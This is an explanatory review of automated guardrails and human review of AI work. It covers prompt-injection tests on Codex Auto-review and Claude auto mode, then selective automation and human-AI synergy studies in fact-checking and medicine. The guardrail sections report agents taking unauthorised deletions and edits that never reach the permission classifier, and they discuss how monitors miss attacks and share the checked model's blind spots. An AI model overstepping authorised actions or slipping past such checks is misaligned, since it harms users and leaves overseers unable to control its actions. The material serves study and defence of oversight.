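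Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications, such as a genuine subject with invented authors. Two carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so a check that only looked up the identifier would have confirmed them. İlter's improved software reported only 5 of the 13 as likely fabrications. He found the rest by reviewing the doubtful entries by hand with the help of an AI assistant.

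### Attention, cost, measurement and repair

The case for automated guardrails is strongest for a well-built check on a well-defined kind of error. A person who approves commands all day gets tired and gets used to saying yes, while software applies the same test to the thousandth command as to the first. In a later comparison with 1,053 paid testers, the share of dangerous commands that auto mode blocked stayed flat however long the session ran. Because the test doesn't change, a check with a blind spot will also miss the same error every time.

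Automated checking also takes little computing power and little of people's time. Cunningham and colleagues used the small probe to decide which exchanges needed closer inspection, which took about a fortieth of the computing power that one larger classifier needed to read everything. A trained reviewer's time offers no comparable saving. OpenAI has a similar automated reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. According to OpenAI, sessions with Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. Most of Codex's actions run in a sandbox (an isolated area where they can do little harm) and need no approval, and Auto-review approves around 99% of the rest. Fewer interruptions are little evidence of safety, though, because a reviewer that approved everything would interrupt people even less.

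Engineers can also measure a guardrail in ways they can't measure a workforce. They can run the same software on thousands of cases and compare how the agent does with and without it. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made this comparison in July 2026 with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model running in Codex, succeeded 19% of the time without a reviewer and 5.8% with Auto-review, so the guardrail stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have worked. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop and the test shows little about how well it works. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review, which could change its result.

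False alarms are much easier to measure than misses. Any company can collect thousands of harmless actions, but real dangerous ones are scarce, which is why Anthropic had only 52. OpenAI measures Auto-review's usability on real internal traffic but tests its safety partly on artificial cases, because that traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

Automated guardrails are easy to repair, which is the advantage hardest to match through training. A company can correct a classifier once for every user, while teaching a thousand people about a new kind of error means reaching each of them and hoping that they remember. Anthropic tried this kind of repair with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared those that got past auto mode. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information,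 such as whether a code repository is public and what state the user's files are in. When Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the miss rate across all the attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

The unseen attacks matter most, because a classifier can easily learn to block the particular examples its makers have studied. The improved version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the repair carried over to new cases. It also missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Repairs can therefore introduce new faults, and a fault in shared software reaches every user at once. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

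### Errors the check was not built for

One objection to automated guardrails is that a filter catches only what it was built to recognise. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested this objection on auto mode with 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files. Many of the requests were deliberately vague. For each request, the researchers defined in advance exactly which items the user's words authorised the agent to touch, and placed very similar forbidden items next to them.

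Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81%. Many of these never reached the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead, and auto mode always allows edits inside the project folder. Of the 93 actions done this way, 51 were unsafe. The agent was using whichever tool was available, not trying to evade the check. The designers had assumed that dangerous actions would come as shell commands.

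The classifier also performed badly on the actions that reached it. It blocked 27 of 91 unsafe actions (30%) and 22 of 69 safe ones (32%), so overall it could not tell them apart. It did fairly well on job cancellations, but when the task was cleaning up branches, auto mode stopped only five of the 22 unsafe actions the agent attempted. Anthropic had cited a vague request to clean up old branches as an example of what auto mode would block.

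Defenders of guardrails can fairly reply that the test was meant to be hard. Ji and colleagues say their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from accidental overreach in ordinary work. They also ran the test before Anthropic gave the classifier the extra information about repositories. Engineers can close a gap once somebody has found it, for example by sending edits of important files to the classifier, although that would add delay and false alarms. But a user who reads the command can spot the mistake without a new rule.

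### Blind spots shared with the model

Many guardrails are language models, and may misunderstand a situation in the same way as the model they check. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model Anthropic had used to build the classifier. If Sonnet interprets "clean up my stale branches" as permission for a broad deletion when acting as the agent, it may well do the same when acting as the checker.

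The 17% miss rate was measured on the model's own errors, so it already includes every case in which the agent and the classifier made the same misjudgment. Artificial errors are less informative because the people who write them may choose mistakes that are easy for a model to recognise. That might be one reason auto mode missed only 5.7% of the artificial data leaks, though leaks may also be easier to spot than overeager actions.

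Designers can reduce the overlap by building checks that work differently from the model and from each other. Withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier helps, because the classifier can't adopt reasoning it never receives. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe and separate classifiers on the same kind of data, and found that the probe's scores matched a classifier's less closely than two classifiers' scores matched each other. Averaging the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either alone or a pair of classifiers. This is good evidence that two different checks can each catch attacks the other misses. It is weaker evidence that they avoid blind spots shared with the model, because the probe reads that model's internal activity.

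Checks of this kind may also become less effective as models change. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, finds that newer models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers, but still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

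## The case for splitting the work between machine and person

Anthropic already advises dividing the work, with auto mode handling routine actions and people reviewing high-stakes changes. Supporters of a third position would make this division systematic by deciding in each case whether the AI or a person should act. Under this approach, known as selective automation, the AI's answer stands wherever the AI does better, and a person decides the rest. Anthropic divides actions by how much harm they could do, while most researchers divide cases by who is more likely to be right.

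Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued for dividing radiology work between AI and people in a July 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". In one of the arrangements Rajpurkar and Topol propose, AI handles some scans entirely, radiologists handle others, and AI and radiologists share the rest. They want hospitals to pilot it first.

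The editorial doesn't specify exactly how to divide the work between machine and person. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026), gives the fullest answer. It presents a method for choosing the division and an experiment that tests it.

### Finding the dividing line

The method is easiest to follow for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a claim is true. The AI gives each claim a probability x of being true. This probability has to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the claims rated 0.7 are true. Anyone with enough claims already known to be true or false can calibrate a model's raw scores. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of true claims in its group.

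If the AI decides alone, it calls a claim true when x is above 0.5 and false when x is below 0.5. It is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. For example, when x is 0.9 or 0.1, it is right 90% of the time.

The other quantity, V(x), is how often people classify a claim correctly after seeing x. Researchers measure it by showing people the AI's probability for many claims and recording how often they are right. The rule is then to automate wherever

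max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and to let a person decide everything else.

In this experiment, people saw the AI's probability that each claim was true. The AI alone did better than they did when that probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people did better in between. For example, out of 1,000 claims that the AI rates at 0.81, it gets 810 right and people get about 790. Out of 1,000 claims that it rates at 0.57, it gets 570 right and people get about 640.

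People who have seen an AI's answer can still do worse than the AI, because they sometimes overrule it when it is right. The rule recommends automation only for this reason. A person who correctly weighed all the evidence, including the AI's answer, would never do worse than the AI, so automation would not improve accuracy.

Once researchers know V(x), they can also predict the results of untried arrangements, provided that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, people told "0.7" would have to do equally well whether the AI rated every claim in the batch at 0.7 or rated half at 0.5 and half at 0.9.

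### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 American adults each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database based on Wikipedia, in which 65% of statements are true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They received only instructions, a few comprehension questions and five practice statements, so they hardly count as trained users. The researchers used their answers to estimate V(x).

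In the second stage of *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2024) tested the predictions on 2,000 new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five policies, which the researchers had registered the month before.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
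| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels (low, middling or high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The best split between AI and people was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, and 2.6 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's probability for every statement. The split therefore achieved synergy, which human-AI teams on average do not.

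Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain statements added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the AI is unsure, its probability gives people little information, so their accuracy, V(x), barely changes with the probability x they see, rising only from 62% when x is 0.5 to 64% when x is 0.57.

Splitting the work also saved time. When people decided every statement with the AI's help, they spent about 45 seconds on each. Under the two splits, the average over all statements, including those nobody had to read, fell to about 20 and 16 seconds.

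All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured results. The two splits were easier to predict, because the AI decided more than half of the statements and the researchers already knew its accuracy on those. The three-level policy was a harder test. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that people would be right 73% of the time when shown the low level and 79% when shown the high one, and the measured figures were 73% and 78%. A simpler method, which assumes that people do equally well whatever the AI tells them, would have predicted 61% and 74%. The largest miss was for people working without the AI, who did better than predicted. Statements that are easy for the AI are probably also a little easier for people, which the method's main assumption does not account for.

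### Why people did worse than the AI they could see

Participants overrated their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they were certain were false and 16% of those they were certain were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that when people combined the AI's probability with their own evidence, they gave the AI roughly the right weight but their own evidence far too much. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

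People also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 0.5. The drop in effort did only modest damage, mostly on statements the AI rated as probably false.

The researchers built a statistical classifier that combined the AI's probability with each participant's own assessment as well as possible, and it was right 75.3% of the time. Training people to weigh the two properly might therefore have made them about as accurate as splitting the work did without any training. To make them much more accurate than that, training would have had to help them find better evidence.

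Professionals may make different mistakes. An earlier study, on which Agarwal and Moehring also worked, found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that experts know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. If so, the dividing line would have to be measured again for each group of users.

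### Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model

GPT-4o is now an old model. Because V(x) describes people and not the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen if they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They ran Sol on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V(x) they had already measured:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
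| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol in place of GPT-4o, the split's advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. People still get about one statement in seven, but they would be only about 3 points more accurate than Sol on these, because most of the statements lie close to the dividing line. Letting people decide everything did not reduce accuracy with GPT-4o, but would now lower it by more than 3 points. Switching to Sol adds 13 points, far more than any way of involving people, although some of that gain comes from web search, without which Sol is right 80.4% of the time.

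Nobody in the study worked with Sol, and people might treat a better model differently. Sol's stated probabilities also appear to be rounded, which makes them less informative. But its true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%, which would leave people even less to correct on statements like these. When the researchers checked 20 of its apparent errors by hand, they attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

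### The same split in other work

Google DeepMind tested a similar division on sentences written by its Gemini models. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time. Giving people those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

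In this study, the AI's help improved results when people could see the web pages and quotations it had found but not its verdict, and the split reached 91.3%. When they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or confidence, they accepted its mistakes too often and gained nothing overall. Agarwal and colleagues had shown people only a probability, which gave them nothing to check.

In a later round, when many of the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full output made them less accurate than they were with no help. Splitting the work still worked, with 90.3% accuracy. The best way to help people with the hard cases may therefore change as they gain experience.

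Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found signs of the same advantage on visual puzzles. They chose puzzles on which the AI was right 60% of the time, and 20 people who saw its probabilities solved 60.5%. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second. This rule would have kept 95% of the AI's right answers, up from 76%, but people would have corrected 31% of its wrong ones, down from 37.5%. The sample is small and nobody worked under this rule, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

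On written logic questions, where the AI was again right 60% of the time, people who read its explanation scored 72.5%. Cohen and colleagues didn't calculate a split for that task, but people gained a lot from working through the AI's argument. Selective automation without discussion between person and AI looks best where the AI can offer only a number.

Medicine also offers some support. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* finds that radiologists were least accurate on the scans that the AI was surest were low-risk, because they flagged many healthy patients as suspicious. Letting the AI clear those scans could spare patients unnecessary follow-up. But a missed disease usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a hospital would want to give missed diseases more weight when deciding which scans the AI may clear.

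### When errors overlap

A person can improve on an uncertain AI only if they have knowledge it lacks. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) build this into a framework with four zones, based on whether the person or the AI is more accurate and how much their errors overlap.

As in Radpour's laboratory example, a second judge can correct the first one's errors only where it doesn't make the same ones. That is a reason to use both a person and a machine when their errors overlap little, and to leave the work to whichever is more accurate when their errors overlap a lot.

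V(x) already reflects some of this. If people had been stumped by the same statements as GPT-4o, they would have been right about half the time at x = 0.5, not 62% of the time. Their unaided assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. Measuring overlap separately can still show whether a split isn't working because people lack the knowledge to help or because they have it and fail to use it.

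### The need for good confidence scores

Selective automation depends on the AI's confidence. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to answer 200 multiple-choice questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. They scored the models by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing would, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

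Recalibrating the scores, as Agarwal and colleagues did, can fix systematic overconfidence but can't add information that the scores lack. An AI that rated every statement in their database at 65% would be perfectly calibrated, because 65% of the statements are true, but its ratings wouldn't help decide which statements to send to a person.

Real models can come close to this. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studies systems that pass a small model's doubtful answers to a larger model instead of a person. On one hard multilingual test, the larger model could correct many of the small models' answers, but the small models' confidence was little better than chance at identifying which ones.

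A calibrated probability is also easier to get for a factual claim than for an agent's action. To use the V(x) rule in Claude Code, engineers would need to estimate the probability that the user had authorised each command, and measure how often users who saw it would decide correctly. Both would be hard because real unauthorised commands are so rare.

### Confident errors

Selective automation accepts an AI's confident errors without a person seeing them. This happens even if the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, since 5% of the answers given with 95% confidence are wrong. The results from Jain and colleagues imply that their fact-checker made about 236 errors, and that about 125 of them, more than half, were on sentences above the confidence threshold and so never reached a person. Even perfect reviewers could not have raised the combined accuracy above about 93.5%.

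The ceiling can be much lower. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a system that interprets clinical notes and is right 71.5% of the time. A verification step accepts 72.3% of its outputs and sends the rest for review. It sends reviewers about 861 wrong outputs but accepts about 564 others, roughly 11% of all cases. Even highly skilled reviewers couldn't reduce that figure, because they don't see the accepted outputs.

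Errors may even be concentrated where a model is most confident. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 expressed the highest possible confidence in 80% of its wrong predictions about whether it would refuse various requests. Predicting refusals is an unusual task, so the figure may not apply to ordinary questions.

Catching errors that the AI makes confidently takes a check that doesn't rely on its confidence. A guardrail that looks up each citation in a database can do this, and so can a person who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. An organisation could also send people a random sample of the confident answers to check. That would catch only a few of the errors, but it would show whether the AI's confidence was still justified.

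### Leaving people only the hard cases

Splitting the work leaves people with the harder cases. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI handled all the easy statements, and people were wrong on more than a third of the rest. Someone who saw only that error rate might conclude that a reviewer was poor at the job.

Reviewers may benefit from seeing a higher proportion of errors. About 62% of the outputs that the orthopaedic system sent for review were wrong, compared with 28.5% of all its outputs. When most items need correcting, reviewers have more reason to stay alert than a user who approves hundreds of harmless commands in a row, and a few false alarms matter little compared with the errors caught.

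But hard cases are tiring. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) points out that most methods for dividing the work treat a person's accuracy as fixed, although it falls as fatigue builds. Its own system, FALCON, tracks how much work a person has done and gives hard cases back to the AI once that person is tired enough to do worse. Agarwal and colleagues could not have detected such a decline under their splits, because each participant judged only eight statements under each policy. A reviewer who handles only doubtful cases all day may do considerably worse than V(x) predicts.

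## Do people with AI beat the AI alone?

In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw GPT-4o's probability for every statement were right slightly less often than GPT-4o would have been alone. If that is typical, an organisation that has a person approve everything an AI produces will make more errors than one that uses the AI's output unchecked. Researchers have compared people, AI, and people working with AI on enough tasks to judge how typical it is.

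### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same task. The experiments gave 370 results on different scales, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

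People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But on average, people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54). The AI still helped people a great deal in those cases, so the pair usually did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

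The AI scored 73% on both the hotel reviews and the birds. People alone did worse than the AI on the reviews, at 55%, and better on the birds, at 81%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

We can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's by assuming, as Radpour did, that the two make independent errors. On the reviews, exactly one of them would be right in about 48% of cases. The pair's overall score of 69% implies that people chose the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, the pair scored 90%, which implies that people chose correctly in about 86% of the cases where exactly one was right, whereas always trusting themselves would have been right in only 61%. So the premise that people can tell which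 answer to believe held for the birds but not for the reviews.

The type of task also mattered. Pairs underperformed on decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the estimated effect was positive (g = +0.19), but with only 34 results the true effect could be zero. Checking an AI's answer for errors is a decision task, so the loss on those tasks is more relevant to reliability.

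Neither explaining the AI's answer nor showing its confidence made a reliable difference, so giving people more information about each answer may not fix the problem.

The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Nearly 98% of the variation between the synergy results came from something other than sampling error, and the researchers could explain only part of it. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The study shows that this arrangement is often less accurate than a good AI would be alone, but it has little evidence about other arrangements. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. In those, the pairs did slightly better than either alone, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

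### Did people have a chance to learn?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments underestimate people because participants had little chance to learn when the AI fails. They re-examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, had no practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Researchers told participants the correct answer after each case in only 10 of the papers.

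Berger and colleagues then compared synergy in experiments with and without feedback:

| Experimental conditions | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback seems to matter most when people also see the AI's explanations. This may be because a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, but people who later find out the answer was wrong can learn what the AI's bad explanations look like.

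The evidence is tentative, though. None of the 74 papers included an experiment that randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each feature recorded in the original meta-analysis, one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction, but they could not adjust for unrecorded features. The intervals are also wide. The +0.30 estimate comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could be a small loss.

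But the method may understate what people can learn. Most studies report only an average over the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned anything. Berger and colleagues found case-by-case data for three studies, in which people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were when the task gave them useful clues.

Learning to follow a better AI can bring a person up to the AI's level. To do better than the AI, the person also has to learn when not to follow it, which is harder if the AI is rarely wrong. Many workplaces also can't provide the feedback that would teach this. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the diagnosis was right, and Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

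### Chatbots and other generative AI

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published an update that covers only generative AI and includes almost none of the same studies. AI agents found the papers for the update, read them and extracted the numbers.

The results are similar to the earlier ones. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The gap was 0.20 when the researchers left out eight outlying experiments. The confidence interval for the 0.35 overlaps with the earlier interval, so we can't conclude that the loss has grown.

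Pairs came closer to synergy when people and AI did different parts of the work, which fits the argument for dividing it. Pairs also showed larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, unlike in the first study. The researchers treat both findings as leads for further study because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to cover outdated models.

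*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that people with AI can do better than the AI alone. It analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. People who talked with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. Both models also helped people on questions that the model could not solve alone, so people were not just copying its answers.

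Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. People who saw the AI's advice did better than people without it when the AI was right, but worse on every question it got wrong. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

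This suggests that questioning an AI is a better way to find its errors than reading its verdict. But the two experiments used different tasks, models and participants, so conversation may not be the whole explanation. People also had plenty to correct, because GPT-4o got 29% of the questions wrong. They would have less to correct with a stronger model, as in Agarwal and colleagues' estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

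Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who do best alone are not always the ones who do best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's skill at working with AI was unrelated to their skill at answering alone. The AI helped people more if they were better at working out what information it had. This supports Kasparov's view that coaching a machine is a separate skill, but it doesn't show that the skill can be taught.

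### Doctors and diagnosis

Several randomised trials in medicine have tested professionals with AI and also measured the AI alone. In the best known, from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors up to six written cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4 alongside their usual references (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024).

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave the same cases to 70 doctors working with a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

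In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5. They asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases, and showed 53 of the doctors GPT-5's suggestions.

| Trial | Model | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
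| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, set up for collaboration | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first two trials graded the doctors' reasoning as well as their diagnoses, while the third counted how often the right diagnosis was among a doctor's top three. The scores are therefore comparable only within each row, and in each row the AI alone scored highest.

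In the first trial, GPT-4 did not significantly help doctors. The comparison with the AI alone may have favored the AI, which attempted the six cases three times using instructions the researchers had refined, while the doctors had to work out for themselves what to ask. When Everett and colleagues designed a better way for doctors and AI to work together, the remaining gap between the doctors and the AI alone was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the shortfall in the first trial may therefore have come from how doctors and AI worked together. Even with the better design, though, doctors with AI did not outperform the AI alone.

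In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI seems to have been influenced by what the doctor had written, which undermines the argument for redundancy.

The kidney specialists' main problem was ignoring good advice. Doctors who saw GPT-5's suggestions first answered wrongly in 178 instances where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these answers and left 93 wrong. Only one of their 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. Bentegeac and colleagues think better interfaces and training in AI literacy might matter as much as the choice of model.

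In a trial of complicated treatment decisions, doctors using a chatbot did as well as the chatbot alone, according to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

Reviews that pool medical studies have not settled whether clinicians with AI beat AI alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten suitable studies published up to June 2025, but only two measured accuracy in diagnosis or interpretation. Their best estimate was that AI multiplied clinicians' accuracy by 1.59, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which includes both a large fall and a large rise in accuracy. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians with AI did not always beat it. A broader analysis of 52 clinical studies of medical AI, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming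 in healthcare*, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely perform as well together as they could.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found that statistically combining human and AI diagnoses gave the most accurate results. Berger and colleagues say that synergy is well documented when a formula combines judgments that people and AI have made independently. So people know things that the AI doesn't, but they often lose that advantage when they have to weigh the AI's answer against their own.

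Screening has better evidence from real patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a type of precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. AI helped the doctors in both trials, but neither trial tested AI alone, so they don't show whether the doctors made the AI more reliable.

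### When to compare with AI alone

If the aim is the fewest errors, and using the AI without a person is a real option, the AI alone is the right baseline for a person working with the AI. Comparing the pair with a person alone gives the person credit for the AI's work. Someone who copied all the AI's verdicts on the hotel reviews would have scored 73%, 18 points more than people alone, without contributing anything.

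In an August 2026 essay in the journal JAMA, former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-writers applied this reasoning to medicine. They argued that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors who use AI at several tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. Medical Economics quotes their claim that having people correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), they rely on the 2024 meta-analysis and on the trial in which GPT-4 scored 92%. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care.

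The essay is right that doctors don't automatically improve an AI that outperforms them. But the −0.54 is an average over many badly designed partnerships, and in the trial by Everett and colleagues, a better design removed most of the loss. The American Medical Association rejects the essay's conclusion. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Patients' preferences matter, but they don't show that a doctor reduces errors.

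AI alone is the wrong baseline where the law requires a person. A judge has to sign a default judgment even if software would be more accurate, so the court needs to know whether the software helps its staff. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring augmentation in such cases. The same applies to much of medicine, because American rules on payment and liability assume that a clinician is in charge, as epocrates points out. One exception, described by Sánchez, is an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye damage. It met the US regulator's targets without a specialist checking its results.

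The baseline can also mislead when a test leaves out part of the job. In the diagnosis trials, someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and written up the relevant facts, so the AI was not really working alone. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that real clinical information is more fragmented, and that their trial can't justify replacing doctors. They cite a review in which language models beat clinicians in 33% of direct comparisons, and less often on more realistic tasks, although the models it covers are now old.

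The choice of scoring standard can also favour the AI, if the AI was trained to reproduce that standard. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight sleep specialists to mark brief awakenings in overnight recordings. Both the AI alone and the specialists with AI scored higher than unaided specialists, but the researchers scored them against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI.

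Accuracy scores miss some harms, such as an unnecessary biopsy or a frightened patient, if nobody recorded them. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the JAMA essay, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with trying to measure and improve the quality of care. Vaccaro and colleagues add that keeping people involved may be worthwhile, even if it lowers average accuracy somewhat, if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

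That is a good reason to keep a doctor only if the doctor catches those errors, and the existing trials are too small to show whether doctors do. The doctors in the trial by Goh and colleagues completed 244 cases. If an AI makes a catastrophic mistake in 1 case in 1,000, a trial of that size has about a 78% chance of containing no such mistake. It would take about 20,000 cases to collect 20 of these mistakes, which is barely enough to roughly estimate what share of them doctors catch.

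## Direct tests of people and automated checks on the same errors

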